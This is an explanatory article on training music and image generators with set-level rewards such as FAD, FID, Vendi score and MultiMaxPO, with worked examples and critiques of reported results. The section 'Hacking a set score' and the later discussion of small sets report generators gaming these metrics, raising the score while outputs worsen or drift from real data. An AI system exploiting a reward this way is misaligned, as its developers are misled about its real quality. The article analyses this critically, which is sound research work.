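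Although all outputs in a set get the same score, the scores don't cancel out, because Zhang and colleagues normalise rewards across a whole batch of 128 prompts. Keeping a separate average for each of millions of training prompts would be impractical. The signal is still crude because it doesn't distinguish between outputs in the same set. If 15 dentists have light skin and one has dark skin, the set scores poorly, and training makes all 16 portraits less likely, including the one that made the set more diverse. Later methods are designed to identify which outputs improved the set's score.

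### Five kinds of reward for music

DRAGON, a method that Bai and colleagues developed for a text-to-music generator, accepts any reward that returns a number for a batch. They trained the generator on five kinds of reward.

| What the reward scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| One song alone | Aesthetic score from a model trained on DMA, their small set of human ratings |
| One song against its prompt | CLAP score |
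| One song against a reference set | Per-song FAD |
| A set of songs against a reference set | Full-dataset FAD |
| A set of songs alone | Vendi score |

Per-song FAD cuts a song into short excerpts and compares the mean and covariance of their embeddings with those of the reference set. It is a per-sample reward because it depends on one song at a time. The reference set can be recordings or written descriptions of music, because CLAP embeds text and audio in the same space.

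### Building a better and a worse batch

When the reward scores single songs, DRAGON makes two songs per prompt and labels the higher-scoring one as better. When the reward scores a set, it uses a greedy procedure:

1. Generate two batches from the same prompts with different random seeds.
2. Score each batch as a set. The higher-scoring one becomes the "better" batch.
3. Go through the prompts in order. For each one, exchange the two songs between the batches, and keep the exchange only if it improves the better batch's score.

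Suppose a song's embedding is a single number and the reference set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. FAD is then (μ − 5)² + (σ − 2)², where μ and σ are the batch's mean and standard deviation. The first batch has embeddings 4, 5 and 7, and the second has 2, 6 and 9.

| Step | Better batch | FAD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 5, 7 | 0.68 | The other batch has 1.20 |
| Exchange the first songs | 2, 5, 7 | 0.11 | Keep |
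| Exchange the second songs | 2, 6, 7 | 0.03 | Keep |
| Exchange the third songs | 2, 6, 9 | 1.20 | Undo |

The procedure ends with 2, 6 and 7 as the better batch and 4, 5 and 9 as the worse one. A song's value depends on the rest of its batch. Replacing 5 with 6 lowered the FAD here, but it would have raised the FAD from 0.68 to 1.01 if the first song had still been 4.

In this example, the procedure finds the best of the eight possible combinations. It can miss the best combination in larger batches because it never revisits a decision. The real batches contain 40 pairs, which allow about a trillion combinations. To save time, each GPU tests exchanges only for the songs it generated.

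The generator then learns from the two batches. Most of the experiments used the Diffusion-KTO loss, a relative of Diffusion-DPO that treats each song separately:

maximise E[ σ( s·β·(A(x) − Ā) ) ], where A(x) = ‖x − f_ref(xₜ)‖² − ‖x − f(xₜ)‖²

Here xₜ is song x with noise added, and f and f_ref are the tuned and reference models' reconstructions of the clean song. A(x) is the tuned model's improvement over the reference model, and Ā is the average improvement across the batch, or zero if that average is negative. The sign s is +1 for songs in the better batch and −1 for songs in the worse one. Training makes the model better at reconstructing the first group and worse at reconstructing the second. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, because it is only used to choose the sign. But a song that halved the FAD gets the same sign as one that barely changed it.

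### What DRAGON achieved

Bai and colleagues trained on 20 rewards and report that the tuned generator beat the original on the reward it was trained on with an average win rate of 81.45%. This average is probably a little too high, because the text gives 81.4% for the eight per-song FAD runs, but the figures for those runs in the main results table average 74.7%.

For set rewards, the team made each comparison on one of 1,000 random subsets of 40 test songs. A small but consistent gain can therefore produce a very high win rate. The run with the highest win rate, 99.8%, lowered its FAD by only about 5.5%, from 0.832 to 0.786.

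In a listening test, 21 people each compared 20 pairs of five-second clips, one from the original generator and one from a version trained on per-song FAD without human ratings. They preferred the trained version 60.95% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 61.2%, a difference of one vote in 420.) A version trained on the aesthetic score did about as well, at 60.2%. So good reference music can replace a small set of ratings, at least for this generator.

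Per-song FAD scores one song at a time, so this result is not evidence for set rewards. Variety also fell sharply, with the Vendi score across the test songs dropping from 12.2 to 7.1. Per-song FAD is lowest when a song's average embedding lies at the centre of the reference set, so training on it pulls every song toward the same point. Full-dataset FAD needs only the average of all songs to lie there. Training on it lowered the Vendi score by only 2% to 3% on average across eight reference sets and encoders, compared with about 18% for per-song FAD.

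### Replacing one image in a hundred

Forty songs are few for estimating a Fréchet distance. Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 images, and generating that many for every reward would be far too slow. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, keep a pool of generated images and change a little of it at a time:

1. Generate 5,000 images, spread evenly over the classes that the generator can draw.
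2. Replace 50 of them, chosen at random, with new images of the same classes.
3. Compute the FID between the altered pool and 5,000 real images. The reward for all 50 new images is minus this FID.
4. Do the same for other subsets, always starting from the original pool, and turn the rewards into advantages with GRPO's formula, using the mean and standard deviation across all the subsets.

If four subsets give FIDs of 13.30, 13.34, 13.36 and 13.40, their advantages are 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Li and colleagues train only on the top quarter of subsets, which here is the first one. They regenerate the pool every ten training steps so that its samples come from a recent version of the generator.

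Since 99% of the pool stays fixed, the change in FID is nearly proportional to the average effect of the new images minus the average effect of the images they replaced. The reward therefore estimates the first variation for 50 images at a time.

The team tested this on SiT, a flow-based generator that draws the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet dataset.

| Measure | Before training | After 450 steps |
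|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 8.30 | 5.77 |
| FD-DINOv2 (lower is better) | 230.4 | 164.9 |
| Precision | 0.698 | 0.729 |
| Recall | 0.753 | 0.726 |
| Coverage | 0.870 | 0.895 |

The generator also improved when measured with DINOv2 embeddings, so it did not just exploit the Inception encoder that FID uses. Precision rose and recall fell slightly, so most of the gain seems to come from more realistic images rather than more varied ones.

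Training the same generator on ImageReward raised FID to 34.26, made the images within each class look alike, and gave them odd rainbow patterns. This is strong evidence that the two rewards affect a generator very differently, but comparing them by FID favours the generator that was trained on FID. The comparison also leaves out ImageReward training with a KL penalty, which might have avoided much of the collapse.

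The gain also depends on the sampler and the number of sampling steps. Li and colleagues added noise at each step during training, as Flow-GRPO does, and the gain was negligible when they sampled from the tuned generator with the usual deterministic method. With the 50 sampling steps used in training, FID was best after 100 updates and then slowly worsened. With 250 steps, FID was best after 450 updates and had risen to 6.04 by 500.

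To avoid the mismatch between samplers, the team also used the reward to choose how to merge checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in its training. The merged model is a weighted sum:

M = w₁·M₁ + … + w₈·M₈

A small network outputs the eight weights w with some randomness. The team merges the checkpoints with those weights, generates images with the deterministic sampler, and computes the reward by subset replacement. Policy gradients then make weights that earn high rewards more likely. The sampler can be deterministic because the randomness comes from the weights.

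On EDM2, a family of ImageNet generators, FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the next size up. The original figures came from an extensive search over ways to merge checkpoints. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the second gain could be noise. Merging is probably safer than full fine-tuning because adjusting only eight numbers leaves little room to exploit the reward. It also means the generator can't learn much.

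### Rewarding the best image in each category

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, start from a list of categories that a set should include. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores each image on every category, takes the best score in the set for each category, and adds these up:

G = Σ_d max over i of r_d(xᵢ)

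where r_d(xᵢ) is the score of image xᵢ on category d. An image's credit on a category is the amount by which the best score would fall without it. For example, here are three pictures of a dog:

| | Photograph | Watercolour | Cartoon | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Picture 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Picture 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Best in set | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | |

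The set scores 1.8. Picture 2 is a clear photograph but adds nothing, because picture 1 already covers that category. Picture 3 adds 0.6 as the only watercolour and 0.1 as the closest to a cartoon. Each picture's scores add up to 1, so a reward based on those individual totals would give no reason to prefer any of the three.

During training, the generator makes 16 images per prompt. For five categories, MultiMaxPO compares each image with every group of four others and averages the image's credit. It then subtracts a baseline, so an image that repeats a well-covered category can have a negative advantage. If every image belongs clearly to one category, the expected score is the coverage objective. Without a KL penalty, this objective is highest when every category has an equal share.

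Researchers who train language models on set rewards disagree about how to assign credit. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives all members of a set the same signal and rules out leave-one-out credit because it would break this sharing. *SPIRAL* (2026) credits each output with the average score of the sets that include it. The possible pairs of the three dog pictures score 1.1, 1.8 and 1.7, so pictures 1, 2 and 3 would get 1.45, 1.40 and 1.75, the same ranking as with leave-one-out credit. Onoda and colleagues show that the quantity leave-one-out credit subtracts doesn't depend on the image itself, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. For the same set reward, the choice therefore affects how noisy training is but not its objective, at least before any normalisation.

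Onoda and colleagues first tested MultiMaxPO on colour. They applied a fixed rule to the pixels of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score them on seven colour categories, such as red, cool and dark grey. They multiplied each score by PickScore to discourage ugly, over-saturated pictures. In sets of 12 images, the best score per colour averaged 0.236 before training, 0.227 after GRPO on single images and 0.370 after MultiMaxPO.

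They then trained on perceived race in pictures of people, with five categories and a CLIP-based classifier. The Fairness Score measures how evenly the categories appear:

F = 1 − Σ_d |p_d − 1/D| / (2·(1 − 1/D))

where p_d is the share of category d among all test images and D is the number of categories. An even split scores 1. If one of five categories has 60% of the images and the others have 10% each, the score is 0.5. The table shows results on 200 occupations, with 16 images for each. "Count-based GRPO" gives higher rewards to images from categories that are rare in their group.

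| Training | CLIP (used in training) | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.784 |
| GRPO on single images | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.769 |
| Count-based GRPO | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.784 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.793 |

The improvement also held when measured with two classifiers not used in training, and PickScore did not fall. The gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where the FairFace result rose from 0.387 to 0.581.

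These scores pool images from all 200 occupations, so they don't show how varied the images for one occupation are. All five categories appeared in 19% of the 16-image sets for a single occupation, up from 9% before training. A generator that produced each category equally often would reach 86%. So either the images for some occupations still lean toward certain groups, or at least one category is still rare across all occupations.

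MultiMaxPO can make rare categories more common but can't create one that the generator never produces. It also needs a list of categories and a way to score them. This is practical for colours or art styles but much harder for something like composition, where nobody has a complete list of good options.

### Hacking a set score

A set reward can remove the incentive to repeat one high-scoring output, but it can still rise while the outputs get worse. DRAGON tuned a music generator on the Vendi score alone, which measures only how varied the songs are. The score across all 2,185 test songs rose by 40.84%, but only 21.1% of the songs beat the original generator's on predicted aesthetics, and the average CLAP score fell from 0.300 to 0.142. On every version of full-dataset FAD that the team measured, the tuned generator did worse than the original in all 1,000 subsets.

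A reference set should prevent this by tying the outputs to real examples, but training on one FAD often made another worse. The table shows win rates against the original generator for five runs trained on full-dataset FAD. ALIM is Adobe's licensed instrumental music, and Song Describer is a public collection.

| Reference set and encoder in the reward | Own FAD | CLAP-FAD, ALIM music | CLAP-FAD, Song Describer music | Predicted aesthetics |
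|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIM music, CLAP | 73.6% | 73.6% | 29.9% | 58.3% |
| Song Describer music, CLAP | 83.2% | 42.4% | 83.2% | 47.7% |
| Song Describer music, autoencoder | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 42.8% |
| ALIM captions, CLAP | 85.4% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 68.8% |
| Descriptions by a language model, CLAP | 99.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |

The last run used 870 music descriptions written by the language model Mixtral. As measured by the same encoder, the generator's output moved closer to these descriptions and further from both collections of real music in nearly every subset.

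This happens because CLAP puts text and audio in different parts of the same space. The FAD between ALIM's music and its captions is nearly 1. The untrained generator's songs had an FAD of only 0.90 against those captions, so a generator that reproduced the real music perfectly would probably do worse on this reward than the untrained one.

This run shows a generator exploiting a metric, but it is less clear that the songs got worse. Predicted aesthetics improved for 64.6% of them, although the aesthetics model also uses CLAP embeddings and could be wrong in the same way as the reward. People did not rate songs from this run.

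Fréchet distances compare only means and covariances, which a small number of images could match. FID uses 2,048-dimensional embeddings, and 2,049 points are enough to match any mean and covariance in that many dimensions. In principle, a generator could get a perfect FID with about two images for each ImageNet class, if images with the required embeddings exist. Training has not produced such a generator, but a low FID does not rule one out.

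DRAGON's batches have one song per prompt, and Li and colleagues' pool has five images per class, so both rewards mostly measure variety across prompts or classes. A music generator that always returned the same song for a given prompt could still get the best possible FAD or Vendi score. The statistical-parity reward and MultiMaxPO avoid this problem by scoring images made from the same prompt.

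*AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for generators that exploit mismatches a fixed encoder misses. It keeps the pretrained encoders and adds one that changes with the generator, so that new mismatches show up in the training loss. The paper reports better results on encoders not used in training. MultiMaxPO uses other classifiers as a similar check. As Onoda and colleagues increased the number of images compared at once beyond five, the CLIP classifier's score kept rising while the scores from the other two classifiers levelled off. They therefore chose five rather than the number with the highest reward.

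### Small sets, shared scores and cost

Small sets can make a generator look better than it is. When Bai and colleagues trained on CLAP-FAD against ALIM music, the average FAD on 40-song subsets fell from 0.214 to 0.207, but the FAD on all 2,185 songs rose from 0.107 to 0.108. Small samples bias FAD in favour of less varied generators, and this generator's Vendi score fell from 12.2 to 11.4, so the apparent gain may come from lost variety.

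Greedy exchange also selects for chance differences between songs. In one test, the team took 2,185 pairs of songs from two generators and used the procedure to select one from each pair. The selected songs had a FAD of 0.074, much better than the 0.106 and 0.116 of the two original sets. No generator in the study came close to that score. Part of a selected set's advantage comes from how its particular songs happen to complement one another, which a generator that samples each song independently can't reproduce.

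A pool of 5,000 images gives a steadier FID, but the 50 new images share one reward. If their effects on FID are independent and similar in size, the correlation between an image's own effect and its reward is at most 1/√50, or about 0.14. Replacing fewer images at a time would give each image a more accurate reward but require more FID calculations. Li and colleagues tried replacing 50, 100 and 200 images, and 50 worked best.

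The choice of images to remove also adds noise. FID varied by about 0.28% between subsets of 50, and Li and colleagues attribute a variation of 0.14% to the random positions of the replaced images. They consider this noise negligible, but normalisation enlarges all the variation in the reward, so the noise's share of that variation matters more than its absolute size. If the two figures are comparable, about a quarter of the reward's variance is unrelated to the quality of the new images. Results also differed unpredictably between settings. A pool of 7,500 images did worse than pools of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000, which suggests that one run per setting is not enough to rank them.

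Computing the set score takes little time. In a timing test by Li and colleagues, FID took 17.6 seconds of a 220-second training step, or 8%, and regenerating the pool added an average of 4.6%. Updating the generator took over 70%. The best SiT run took about 20 hours on 16 GPUs. DRAGON's exchanges also require little computation, because the songs need embedding only once and each exchange changes only the batch's mean and covariance. MultiMaxPO needs more images per prompt than there are categories to cover, so its computation grows with the number of categories. Sixteen images are enough for five categories, but a list of 100 art styles would need more than 100 images for every prompt.

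### Matching the data and pleasing people

When a model is trained on a Fréchet distance, the reference set defines a good output, and small choices about that set can change the distance by more than training does. ALIM and Song Describer are both collections of human-made music, yet the CLAP-FAD between them is about 0.1, nearly the same as the untrained generator's distance from ALIM. When Bai and colleagues encoded the same Song Describer recordings with two sets of preprocessing options that treated loudness and excerpts differently, the FAD between the results was 0.069, about ten times the improvement from training on CLAP-FAD against ALIM music.

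The reference set also has to fit the prompts. All of DRAGON's training prompts came from ALIM, and training toward Song Describer's music lowered predicted aesthetics more often than it raised them. Image models would have the same problem with open-ended prompts. Li and colleagues could match real and generated images by class, but there is no ready set of real photographs for a prompt like "a dog on the moon", and they leave open-ended prompts to future work.

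Even a well-matched reference set contains typical works rather than the ones people like best, so a generator whose images people prefer can get a worse FID. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) uses Fréchet distances as a differentiable training loss, which gives every image its own gradient. In its experiments, generators trained with newer encoders produced better-looking images but often had a worse FID. The best generators already get a better FID than real validation images, but their outputs are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

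In DRAGON's eight runs on full-dataset FAD, the tuned generator won on predicted aesthetics an average of 54% of the time, compared with 85% when the team trained directly on the aesthetic score. A set reward can therefore limit the loss of variety without raising quality much. These studies also lack formal human evaluation of set rewards. DRAGON's listening test covered only per-sample rewards, Li and colleagues compared images by eye without a formal study, and Onoda and colleagues left human evaluation to later work.

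A developer who wants both quality and variety can train on a preference reward and a set reward together. Zhang and colleagues combined ImageReward with a reward for skin-tone balance and a third reward for including the right objects.

| Training reward | ImageReward | Distance from an even split of skin tones (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.659 |
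| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Training on either reward alone made the other measure worse. Training on both kept 84% of the gain in ImageReward and 77% of the gain in balance.

Bai and colleagues had less success when they randomly chose either the Vendi score or the aesthetic score as the reward at each training step. The Vendi score rose by 11%, and 52% of songs beat the original generator's on predicted aesthetics. They describe the result as diverse, high-quality music, but the CLAP-FAD from ALIM music rose from 0.107 to 0.224. Skin-tone balance may be easier to combine with a preference reward because it requires variety in only one attribute, whereas the Vendi score rewards any difference between songs, including faults that the aesthetics model does not detect.
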